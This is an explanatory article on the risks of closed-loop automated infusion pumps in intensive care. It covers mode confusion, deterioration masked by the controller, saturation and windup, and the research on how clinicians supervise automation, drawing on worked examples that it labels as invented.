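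Other treatments can affect a pump's dosing in ways that mislead nurses. For example, a nurse gives a patient extra sedation before turning them, and the sedative lowers the patient's blood pressure. A closed-loop pump controlling noradrenaline responds by raising the dose. If the pump measures only blood pressure, it cannot distinguish the sedative's effect from worsening sepsis. A second nurse who arrives later and sees only the higher noradrenaline dose may wrongly conclude that the infection is getting worse. If another closed-loop device controls the sedation, the two devices can affect each other, and the FDA asks manufacturers to work out how.

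### Changing the syringe

A controller records the rate it ordered, which is not always the rate the patient received. Vasoactive drugs, which act on the heart and blood vessels, often run from a syringe that staff have to replace when it is nearly empty. Noradrenaline is one example. *Vasoactive drug syringe infusion pump changeover* (Li et al., 2026) reviewed ten studies of ways to change the syringe, four of them randomised trials. The change can interrupt the drug and make the patient's circulation unstable. Pumps that automated the change were best at avoiding falls in blood pressure and also saved nurses time. Overlapping the old and new infusions while tapering increased the risk of blood pressure going too high.

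Those findings concern changeover methods, so applying them to a closed-loop controller is an inference. Suppose the noradrenaline stops for two minutes during a syringe change, and the controller gets no signal that it has stopped. The patient's blood pressure falls. The nurse changing the syringe knows why, but the controller raises the rate, and the new syringe then delivers that higher rate to a patient who needed only the original one.

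An adaptive controller could make things worse. It would record a rising dose and a falling blood pressure, and might adjust as if the patient had stopped responding to noradrenaline. It would then set larger doses than the patient needed, well after the nurse had forgotten about the syringe.

### Mode confusion

In all of these cases, the nurse could fully understand the pump and still disagree with it. In mode confusion, by contrast, a person is mistaken about the device's operating state.

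Suppose staff roll the insulin patient over to wash them, and the sensor comes loose. The pump detects the fault, sounds an alarm and enters its fallback mode, where it keeps delivering a fixed 4 units an hour. A colleague silences the alarm, pushes the connector back in and assumes automatic control has resumed. The screen shows a glucose of 8 and insulin at 4 units an hour, the same as before.

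An hour later the nurse stops the feed for the scan, expecting the pump to cut the insulin within about half an hour. This time the pump doesn't cut it, even late, and glucose falls by 4 mmol/L an hour. The nurse was right about the feed, the glucose and the insulin the patient needed, but wrong about what the pump would do.

A nurse may also make the opposite mistake and believe that the pump is in manual mode when it is still in automatic mode. If the nurse then gives glucose by hand to treat a low reading, the pump may respond to the rising glucose with more insulin.

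A device can also change mode without any fault. The FDA gives the example of an oxygen system that switches between separate algorithms for low, normal and high oxygen levels as the patient's condition changes. The FDA wants the interface to show the current mode and each switch. It treats mode confusion as a foreseeable risk but reports no cases from infusion pumps, so how often such confusion occurs on wards remains an open question.

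### When the pump is ahead of the nurse

So far the nurse has mostly been right, but this is partly because the examples started with something the nurse knew. It's easy to construct one that goes the other way. Suppose the feed is running normally and the patient's infection gets worse, so that $F$ rises from 6 to 7. Glucose starts to climb by 1 mmol/L an hour. A pump with continuous readings can begin raising the insulin towards 4.7 units long before the nurse's next hourly check. By then the glucose may be only slightly above 8, and the nurse may see nothing worth investigating. The clearest sign of trouble would be the insulin rate. (A patient can get considerably worse in this way while the readings stay normal.)

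Clinicians admit to missing things. One of the Bristol doctors whom Clark and colleagues interviewed said that "we all miss things in the data", and described making a decision before someone pointed out a drug or an abnormal blood test. A nurse in the same study said that staff can overlook a patient's infection status in the rush of an admission. Another doctor would welcome an alert as a reason to look again, but wouldn't act on it alone. They were discussing decision support, so their remarks don't establish that a pump would catch what they miss, though it is plausible.

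The clinician's picture can also be wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave US critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis. Without AI advice, only 47.1% of the physicians' decisions matched a treatment that a panel of five experts considered optimal. Together, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, so a pump that matched one physician's choice would have differed from many of the others.

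The same team tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 earlier patients. By a statistical estimate, following its recommendations was associated with better outcomes overall than the clinicians' actual decisions. But the advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and for those whose reasonable treatment options varied widely. If infusion pumps have the same weakness, they would perform best with the patients nurses need the least help with.

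### Disagreeing about the patient, or misunderstanding the pump

A nurse's picture of the patient may differ from the pump's, or the nurse may misunderstand what the pump is doing. Sujan and colleagues mentioned both as ways to end up out of the loop, but the two problems need different remedies. Entering in the pump that the feed has stopped would not help a nurse who wrongly believes the pump is in automatic mode, and a large label showing the mode would not supply the pump's missing record of the feed.

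Asking a nurse what the pump will do next is one way to tell whether the nurse misunderstands the pump or disagrees with its rate. A nurse who predicts the next rate correctly but considers it wrong disagrees about the patient or the goal, while an incorrect prediction means the nurse has misunderstood the pump.

| Problem | Which picture is wrong or incomplete? | Information that would expose it |
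|---|---|---|
| The feed has stopped | The pump's picture of the patient | A list of what the pump takes into account |
| The goals differ | Neither, necessarily | The pump's target, and who set it and when |
| The pump has misjudged insulin sensitivity | The pump's picture of the patient | Its forecast next to the glucose that followed |
| Insulin has not acted yet | Either one | The total dose over the last few hours |
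| The sensor is faulty | The pump's picture of the patient | A separate blood sample |
| Another drug has changed the reading | Either one | The times of other treatments next to the dose changes |
| A syringe change interrupted the drug | The pump's record of the dose | The amount that reached the patient |
| The mode has changed | The nurse's picture of the pump | The current mode, and when and why it changed |

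Some of this information is less useful than it looks. In the insulin example, the forecasts for both patients would have matched the readings perfectly while glucose stayed steady, so a wrong estimate of insulin sensitivity would have shown up only once something changed.

A clinician can also have both problems at once. One participant in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* assumed the AI had based its recommendation on central venous pressure, which doctors use to judge whether a patient needs fluid. The explanation on the screen instead listed blood urea nitrogen, which reflects kidney function. The clinician, who already had doubts about the advice, then had to spend effort guessing where it came from.

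### How ICU clinicians handle advice they disagree with

The closest research is on software that advises on fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. It shows what ICU clinicians do when an algorithm's dose conflicts with their own assessment of a patient. However, the studies used records, written cases or a mannequin rather than live patients, and none involved nurses supervising a working pump.

In their 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues chose four real patients' records at moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians usually did, and asked 24 participants to think aloud as they decided. Seven ignored the AI. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating, such as accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, changing the amount, or postponing one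 of the treatments. Overall, participants matched the AI's choice in about 42% of decisions, compared with 33% when they couldn't see it.

Eleven of the 24 participants said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. One said that if the AI disagreed about how much fluid to give, they would walk into the room, do both tests and decide from the results. This is a good way to resolve a disagreement because it adds information that neither the clinician nor the pump had. But these were hypothetical answers given over a video call, with no patient to examine.

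In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 ICU doctors in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses, and then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and for two of the six patients they made them unsafe by suggesting extreme doses.

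The doctors looked at the AI's screen about 37% more when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. This seems to contradict what the participants in the video calls said, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show that doctors don't check. The eye-tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, they had all just examined the patient, and there is little more to learn from looking at a mannequin again.

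Festor and colleagues also asked doctors whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, as a closed-loop pump does. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's higher figure of 92% for unsafe doses includes cases where the doctor would have let the dose through but had asked for a senior opinion. Without a senior opinion, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have reached the patient.

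If 1% of a pump's doses were unsafe and doctors stopped doses at the same rates (83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones), they would stop 83 unsafe doses and about 2,870 safe ones out of every 10,000. The rates would probably change with experience of a real pump, but clinicians who act on every disagreement could interrupt a lot of good treatment.

These doctors also had no time pressure, and they had chosen their own doses a few minutes before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two. A nurse supervising a pump often lacks these advantages.

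Seeing a machine's recommendation can also change a clinician's own decision. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to prescribe for written cases. AI suggestions shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour and their vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with doctors who saw no suggestion. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed produced no significant shift, and adding a simple explanation to the AI's suggestion did not increase its influence. So a nurse's agreement with the pump is weaker confirmation if the nurse saw the pump's rate first than if the nurse wrote down a rate before looking.

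This influence is not necessarily harmful. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 228 physicians in an experiment. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made optimal choices in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the recommendation. They followed it too often, and showed no clear sign of following good advice more than bad. But when the advice was bad, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, with a little more or less fluid or vasopressor, and this was often a good choice. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The result does not show that the AI helped, because the difference from the physicians' unaided rate of 47.1% was not statistically significant.

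Clinicians may be more willing to accept AI input on some decisions than on others. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI information in sepsis decisions, reports friction when the AI intervened in fairly standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors. There was less friction when it addressed decisions with more room for judgement, such as how much fluid to give. This is mildly encouraging for insulin pumps, which mostly determine how much insulin to give.

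However, an advisory system lets clinicians improve a recommendation before acting on it, and a closed-loop pump may not. If the pump accepts neither a temporary limit nor information about the feed, a nurse who disagrees with it can only let it run or stop it. For the patient going to the scanner, insulin at 4 units an hour makes glucose fall by 4 mmol/L an hour, and stopping the insulin makes it rise by 2 mmol/L an hour. The nurse knows the right rate is about 1.3 units an hour and needs a way to give it.

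## How can a patient get worse while the readings stay normal?

An automated insulin pump can cause masked deterioration, in which a patient gets worse while blood glucose stays normal. If an infection worsens, the pump promptly gives more insulin, so the change appears in the infusion rate, which staff may have little reason to look at.

The FDA warns in the user-interface section of its 2023 guidance that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's deterioration. Without closed-loop control, a clinician has two chances to notice it. The monitor may sound an alarm because the measurement has changed, or the clinician may have to change the dose and wonder why. A device that adjusts the dose itself and holds the measurement steady can remove both chances. The FDA gives no example from a real patient, but the mechanism follows from the controller's purpose, which is to keep the measurement steady.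 The better a controller does this, the less the deterioration shows in the readings.

### A slow bleed

Suppose a patient is on noradrenaline after abdominal surgery and starts to bleed slowly inside the abdomen. The patient needs blood or fluid, and probably a surgeon. Noradrenaline can raise blood pressure, but it does not replace the lost blood.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the model is linear, so each extra unit of the drug always has the same effect. Mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is

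$$\text{MAP} = P + 100 \times u$$

where $P$ is the pressure the patient would have without the drug (in mmHg) and $u$ is the noradrenaline rate in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The target is 65 mmHg, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the pressure falls to 60. At first $P$ is 55, so a rate of 0.10 supplies the missing 10 mmHg. The bleeding then lowers $P$ by 10 mmHg an hour.

If an ordinary pump stays at 0.10, the pressure falls along with $P$ and sets off the alarm after 30 minutes. A closed-loop pump raises the rate by 0.10 an hour, which exactly offsets the bleeding, until the rate reaches its limit of 0.30 at two hours. The pressure starts to fall only then, and the alarm sounds at 2 hours 30 minutes.

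| Time | Pressure without the drug ($P$) | Pressure at a fixed rate of 0.10 | Pressure under automatic control | Automatic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 0.10 |
| 0:30 | 50 | 60 (alarm) | 65 | 0.15 |
| 1:00 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 0.20 (doubled) |
| 1:30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 0.25 |
| 2:00 | 35 | 45 | 65 | 0.30 (limit) |
| 2:30 | 30 | 40 | 60 (alarm) | 0.30 |

By the time the later alarm sounds, the patient is much sicker. At the ordinary pump's alarm, $P$ is 50, and the nurse can still triple the noradrenaline while someone looks for the bleeding. At the closed-loop pump's alarm, $P$ is 30 and the pump has reached its noradrenaline limit. If the syringe ran out then, the pressure would fall towards 30. The extra drug is also a risk, because too much vasopressor can harm the kidneys and heart (*Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation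 controllers*, 2026).

In this model, the alarm delay is the extra pressure the pump can add divided by the rate of decline. The pump can add 100 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 20 mmHg, which lasts two hours at a decline of 10 mmHg an hour. A slower bleed stays hidden for longer, so if $P$ fell by only 5 mmHg an hour, automatic control would delay the alarm by four hours. Raising the pump's limit to 0.50 would also double the original delay to four hours, but it would maintain the patient's pressure for those four hours.

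An alert triggered by a doubled infusion rate would sound at one hour, with the pressure still at 65. That is half an hour later than the ordinary pump's alarm but 90 minutes earlier than the closed-loop pump's. The alert would never sound for a patient who started at 0.20, because the doubled rate would be 0.40, which is above the limit.

### Raising the dose by hand

A nurse who adjusts noradrenaline by hand also keeps the pressure up. Suppose the nurse adds 0.05 each time the pressure falls to 60, which in this example happens every 30 minutes. Each increase brings the pressure back to 65. The fourth, at two hours, takes the rate to 0.30, and no more drug is available when the pressure falls to 60 again at 2 hours 30 minutes, exactly as with the closed-loop pump.

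A nurse who has raised the dose by hand four times in two hours would probably have asked why well before the fourth increase. When a closed-loop pump makes those increases, they show up only as a number on a screen.

A nurse who adjusts the dose by hand can still miss that the patient is getting worse. If the shift changes after the second increase, the next nurse inherits a rate of 0.20 and may assume it is normal for this patient. A busy nurse may also make each change out of habit. In Endsley's terms, a nurse who raises the dose necessarily perceives the increase, but comprehending what it means still takes thought.

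A rising rate also doesn't identify the cause. Sedation or worsening sepsis could lower $P$ without any bleeding. The patient may also have become less sensitive to the drug, so the true multiplier is no longer 100. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, describe laboratory evidence that inflammation and noradrenaline itself (norepinephrine in American usage) reduce the number of receptors through which the drug acts. A nurse who notices the doubled rate still has to examine the patient to find out what has changed.

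### When the pump reaches its limit

A pump is saturated when it has reached its maximum or minimum permitted rate and cannot correct any further. For example, an insulin pump that has cut its rate to zero cannot stop glucose from falling, because it has no way to add sugar.

In the bleeding example, the pump reaches its maximum rate at two hours and can't compensate any further, but the pressure is still exactly 65, a normal reading. The FDA recommends that a device tell the user when it is approaching its safe limits and when it can no longer control the patient, such as when the rate has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without the patient reaching the target. A pump that waited until the pressure missed its target would give no message until after two hours. The educator in the SAM interviews had much the same worry about insulin.

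A saturated pump can also cause trouble once the patient improves. Unless designers prevent it, a PID controller keeps adding up past error while the pump is stuck at its limit, which engineers call windup. Suppose the bleeding patient's pressure is 55 at three hours, and a transfusion then lifts $P$ from 25 to 45. The right rate is now 0.20, but the pump is still giving 0.30, and the pressure jumps to 75.

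Over the previous hour, the error grew steadily from 0 to 10 mmHg, adding up to 5 mmHg-hours. A controller that relied entirely on this sum would need half an hour at 10 mmHg above the target to cancel it, and would not lower the rate until then. High pressure could restart the bleeding. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists protection against windup among the core safety mechanisms.

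### When the dose swings up and down

Oscillation is a repeated swing of the dose and the measurement above and below their correct levels, often caused by delay. According to Felippe and colleagues, a change in a noradrenaline infusion takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure. As with insulin, a controller that keeps raising the rate before the first increase has taken effect will overshoot, then cut the rate too far for the same reason.

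The controller in the trial by Merouani and colleagues changed the noradrenaline rate every seven minutes, but the researchers estimated that blood pressure peaked about 15 minutes after the rate did. The controller could therefore make a second change before the first had taken full effect. In the closed-loop patient whose chart they published, the rate rose and fell in waves, while in the comparison patient it came down in a straight line. The researchers considered the waves an advantage because they thought a varying dose suited patients better and reduced the total amount of drug. It is at least as plausible that the waves occurred because the controller was reacting too soon, and the researchers recommended a 15-minute interval for later studies.

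Oscillation in the infusion rate makes a slow trend hard to spot. If the rate swings between 0.08 and 0.16 every half-hour, a nurse who finds it at 0.14 cannot tell whether the patient is deteriorating or the pump is near the top of a swing. The nurse would need to see the rate over the past few hours.

Summary figures can also hide oscillation, since a patient's pressure can stay within the target range most of the time while swinging from one end of it to the other. More elaborate software does not necessarily help. Felippe and colleagues describe a system that gave obstetric patients two vasopressors according to fairly simple rules. After its developers added a feature that sped up or slowed down doses according to the trend in blood pressure, the typical error rose from 9.5% to 13.1% and the pressure swung more, probably because the feature reacted to noise in the finger-cuff readings.

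### Lactate, urine output and heart rate

Noradrenaline can maintain the bleeding patient's blood pressure without restoring blood flow. Because the heart has less blood to pump, the organs may receive too little even at 65 mmHg. Tissues short of oxygen produce lactate, which staff can measure in a blood sample. The kidneys make less urine, and the heart usually beats faster to compensate. The pump in this example does not control lactate, urine output or heart rate, so they may still show a change that the blood pressure no longer shows.

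Urine output, lactate and heart rate are not very dependable signs that a patient is getting worse. Urine output takes time to measure, and lactate is known only when someone takes a sample. The heart speeds up partly in response to low blood pressure, so a pump that holds the pressure at its target may weaken that sign too.

Staff could easily misread these signs in patients like those in a trial at two French hospitals. *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) reports on 53 patients in intensive care after major surgery, most of whom had just had a liver transplant. Before surgery, 22 of the 53 were taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart and can stop it from speeding up during a bleed. Median lactate at the end of surgery was 2.7 mmol/L in one group and 3.4 in the other, compared with a normal level of below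 about 2. A nurse who saw a lactate of 3 soon afterwards could reasonably put it down to the operation.

These patients also had a monitor that estimated how much blood the heart pumped with each beat, a more direct clue to bleeding, and staff used it to decide when to give fluid. Lactate two hours after arrival did not differ significantly between the groups, but the researchers did not test whether lactate or any other sign would warn staff of a deterioration masked by the controller.

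### What the trials measured

Closed-loop control of blood pressure has clear benefits. Felippe and colleagues cite observations that patients on noradrenaline infusions are outside their target range about half the time, and that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low pressure. A controller can respond sooner, and its work isn't interrupted by other patients' needs.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón et al., 2026) reviewed six randomised trials with 215 patients. In the five trials with comparable blood pressure figures, closed-loop patients spent on average 34 percentage points more of the time in the target range than patients whose clinicians adjusted the drug by hand (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). They also spent 18 points less of the time with low pressure.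 The controllers used methods such as fuzzy logic, PID equations and predictive rules, so these results are evidence about closed-loop drug delivery, not about pumps that learn.

In the trial by Coeckelenbergh and colleagues, the median patient spent 80% of two hours in the target range under closed-loop control, compared with 42% when ICU nurses adjusted the noradrenaline. Some of that gap may be because the target, 80 to 90 mmHg, was higher than the nurses were used to. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* reports that 30 patients had low pressure during surgery for a median of 1.6% of the time under closed-loop control and 15.4% under manual control. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a 2023 review, reports similar figures of 1.4% and 12.5% from an ICU study after heart surgery.

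Three researchers on the French trial part-own Sironis, the company that developed its controller, although Sironis did not fund the trial. Two of them, Maxime Cannesson and Joseph Rinehart, also co-authored the other four trials behind the pooled pressure results. The improvement is large and consistent, but it would be more convincing if an unconnected group repeated it.

The trials have not shown that patients do better as a result. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in total noradrenaline, adverse events or time in intensive care, but this does not establish that closed-loop and manual control are equally safe. The estimated risk of major adverse events under closed-loop control was 0.73 times the risk under manual control, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44. The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in risk to more than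 a tripling.

There is less evidence on fluids. *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* (Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues, 2015) was a nonrandomized comparison of surgical patients on a closed-loop fluid system with similar patients whose clinicians managed the fluid manually. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* (2024), the closed-loop patients spent significantly more time in a state where extra fluid would not have made the heart pump much more. A fluid controller could presumably mask a bleed too, by replacing the lost volume, and the bleed would then show up in the total amount of fluid given.

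Time in target is also the wrong measure for detecting masked deterioration. In a two-hour trial, the invented bleeding patient would have had a perfect score, with 100% of the time at the target pressure, while $P$ fell from 55 to 35. A real study suggests how little a normal pressure may reveal about the patient. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* (2022) followed 12 surgical patients, whose pressure was below the target range for a median of only 1.8% of the operation, but the controller was giving them noradrenaline for 94.6% of it.

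### Overrides and awareness

Merouani and colleagues ran the longest of the six trials, following 39 patients with septic shock until they no longer needed noradrenaline or died. The median patient needed the drug for 28.5 hours under closed-loop control and 57.5 hours when doctors decided the dose. Seven patients in each group died within 28 days. The unit had no protocol for nurses to reduce the drug, so part of the difference in treatment time may be simply because the controller reconsidered the dose every seven minutes. The researchers treated the time on noradrenaline as the duration of shock, which is a sensible measure of illness when the drug is keeping blood pressure normal.

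Their system also had an alarm for large dose changes. The controller could change the rate by up to 20% at a time without approval, but above 1 mg an hour, two consecutive 20% changes set off an alarm, and a clinician had to assess the patient and accept or reject the new rate. This would restore some of the awareness lost through automation, at least when a patient deteriorates quickly. It would not have caught the slow bleed, because the rate in that example never rises by more than about 12% in seven minutes.

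Doctors in the trial could also take over at any time, but Merouani and colleagues do not report how often they did so or how often they rejected a change. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues report that their controller never failed, but they don't count overrides either. Felippe and colleagues mention an early obstetric system that staff had to interrupt in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the blood pressure readings. Felippe and colleagues also found that studies often described overrides and the time taken to regain control without measuring them.

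Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues collected no outcomes on what the supervising clinician knew. Neither Merouani's team nor Coeckelenbergh's reports asking nurses or doctors what the current dose was, whether it had been rising, or what they expected to happen next. In the French trial, an investigator also stayed in the room throughout for safety, but an ICU nurse with other work may not watch the pump as closely. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* (2024) mentions concerns that relying solely on closed-loop devices could give caregivers a false sense of security. These trials cannot show whether it does.

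How the bleeding patient fares depends largely on whether anyone looks at the infusion rate. An ordinary pump left alone would have let the blood pressure fall to 45 within two hours, and studies have linked even brief periods of low pressure to kidney and heart damage. If a nurse notices the doubled rate at one hour, the closed-loop pump will have kept the pressure up until then, and 90 minutes will remain before it falls to 60. If nobody notices until the alarm, the pump will have used up its reserve of noradrenaline compensating for a bleed that a surgeon could have been looking for.

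## How well do clinicians supervise automation that usually works?

A bleeding patient on the pump has the best chance if a nurse notices within an hour that the noradrenaline rate has doubled. A nurse who has used the pump for six months without a problem may check it less often than that, and may have good reason to, given their other work. Laboratory experiments suggest that people who supervise automation often do badly when it suddenly fails. Clinical studies have concentrated on how well the automation chooses doses, so they offer much less evidence about how well clinicians catch a failure and take over.

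### A failure during a night shift

Suppose a patient's feed and stress raise glucose by 6 mmol/L an hour, and an AI-driven pump keeps it at 8 mmol/L with 4 units of insulin an hour. With an ordinary pump, a nurse would work out the insulin rate every hour. The AI-driven pump calculates it automatically, so the nurse rarely needs to touch the pump except to change the syringe.

The nurse also reads fewer numbers. The screen shows a glucose of 8, which looks fine from the doorway, so the nurse doesn't check the insulin rate or the feed. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators notice odd behaviour in the measurements they use to control a process, but may be poor at noticing it in other measurements. Keeping a log doesn't necessarily help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, and the same could easily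 happen with an hourly glucose chart.

After a few hours of supervising the pump, the nurse understands less about the patient. According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a process by hand remembers predictions and decisions about it more than raw data, and these take time to build up. Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A nurse who has seen the same reading of 8 four times hasn't built up that knowledge, and may not have thought about what would happen if the feed stopped.

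Suppose the feeding tube slips at 3:00, a colleague stops the feed, and the glucose sensor sticks at 8 mmol/L at the same moment. The patient now needs only about 1.3 units of insulin an hour, but the pump keeps giving 4 units, and glucose falls by 4 mmol/L an hour. When the nurse looks in at 3:30, the true glucose is 6, but the screen shows 8 and the patient seems well. By 4:15 the true glucose is 3 and the patient is sweating. The pump has not sounded an alarm because its reading is still normal.

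The nurse takes a blood sample, stops the insulin and gives glucose. Choosing a new insulin rate is harder because the nurse must find out when the feed stopped, how much insulin the pump has given since then, and how much of that insulin has yet to act. Bainbridge warns that someone who must act quickly after taking over can use only minimal information, because they have had no time to check and think.

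Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car, and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. Nurses taking over an insulin infusion would presumably need much longer to regain full control, because they can't see the insulin still working in the patient's body the way a driver can see the road.

This sequence isn't inevitable. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings even on whether drivers look away from the road more when the car does part of the driving. A nurse may also use the time saved to be at the bedside.

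### Why a more reliable pump can be harder to supervise

Suppose a pump has a serious fault once in 500 twelve-hour shifts. A nurse who checks it every hour makes 6,000 checks for each fault. If a check takes a minute, that is 100 hours of work to find one fault. A nurse who works 150 shifts a year would encounter a fault about once every three years, and between faults the checks would seem unnecessary.

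The nurse may therefore start to check less often. For example, if an earlier version of the pump failed once in 50 shifts and nurses checked it hourly, each failure would last 30 minutes on average before someone found it. Over 1,000 shifts, there would be 20 failures and 10 hours of wrong doses. If the newer pump fails only twice in 1,000 shifts but nurses now check it every four hours, each failure would last two hours on average, for a total of four hours of wrong doses.

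By that measure the newer pump is safer, although nurses supervise it less well. But two failures lasting two hours each could be worse for patients than 20 short ones. In the example with the stuck sensor, 30 minutes takes glucose from 8 to 6, which is harmless. Two hours at the same rate would in theory take it to zero, and the patient would be in severe danger well before then. Whether greater reliability makes care safer therefore depends on how quickly an unnoticed failure becomes harmful, as well as how often failures happen.

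Bainbridge points out that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in real time, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Similarly, a nurse supervising an adaptive pump can judge whether 6 units an hour is plausible, but probably not whether it should have been 5.

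Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

### Complacency, automation bias and skill loss

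Researchers often discuss complacency, automation bias and skill loss together, but a nurse can have any one of them without the others.

Complacency means monitoring automation less often or less carefully because of a belief that it is accurate. The nurse would be complacent if they stayed away from the bed between 3:00 and 4:15 because the pump had always been right. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Few ICU nurses can watch one pump for that long, so competing work is the more likely cause of poor monitoring on a ward.

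Automation bias means believing or following automated output without verifying it. For example, a nurse might see a patient sweating, a possible sign of low glucose, but attribute it to fever because the screen shows a normal glucose. The nurse has checked often enough but has given the screen too much weight.

Psychologists divide the errors that result into omissions, where a person does nothing because the automation has not raised an alarm, and commissions, where a person follows its wrong advice. Software that recommends a dose can lead to both. A closed-loop pump gives its supervisor little advice, so omissions are probably the greater danger. The NASA report *Automation* notes that many industries introduced automated decision aids explicitly to reduce human error, but these aids can also lead people to make new errors.

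Skill loss affects how well a nurse responds after finding a problem. A nurse may recognise low glucose at once and stop the pump, but then restart the insulin at a poor rate because they have not worked one out for a year. In the industrial studies that Bainbridge describes, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Someone out of practice may control the process like a beginner again. They also find it hard to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment.

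The first nurses to supervise AI-driven pumps will have adjusted insulin by hand for years. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied in the same way on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An early trial could therefore show nurses taking over from the pump competently, but give little idea of how nurses without that experience would manage ten years later.

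Reminders to check the pump could help with complacency, and practice could help nurses who can't choose a safe rate, but neither would fix the other problem. Skill also affects how operators feel about the job. Bainbridge observes that skilled operators know they can take over if necessary, while operators without that confidence have dull work that carries heavy responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, operators went back to manual control at night unless managers were there.

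### What happened in laboratory experiments

Bainbridge argued from experience and earlier research. Endsley and Kiris tested the idea experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the decision-making, then made the system fail. People with poorer situational awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely occurred because automation had moved people from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

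This would explain why putting more numbers on a screen may not be enough. Nurses can read the glucose level, its trend and the current dose on the pump without relating them to one another, which they would have to do to work out an insulin rate themselves.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss it in a debate about this kind of evidence. The degree of automation was higher if the system did more of a task, or if it chose or carried out actions instead of only presenting information. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by each measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 would mean that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that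 it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

People with more automation generally performed better while it worked and worse after it failed. The trend in workload fell just short of statistical significance. These figures measure how consistent the direction was, but not how much worse people performed.

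Results for awareness were also mixed across the experiments. Five of the 11 linked more automation to poorer awareness, four found no effect, and two linked it to better awareness. The correlation between automation and awareness was −0.84 in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, and +0.60 in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for which Endsley and Kaber used a different control task. In the 1999 experiment, people with more automation also reported a higher workload.

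The result that seems most relevant to an AI-driven pump comes from six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is rather fragile. Moving from a screen that shows the glucose trend to a pump that chooses the dose is the same kind of change, and the paper uses an automated infusion pump as an example of automation that carries out an action.

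The meta-analysis *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* found no medium degree of automation that avoided the problem. Many researchers had hoped such a level would keep people involved enough, but each increase in automation seemed to add some risk at takeover. The paper recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over matters. For an insulin pump, that could mean asking a nurse to approve each change, which would remove much of the reason for having a closed loop.

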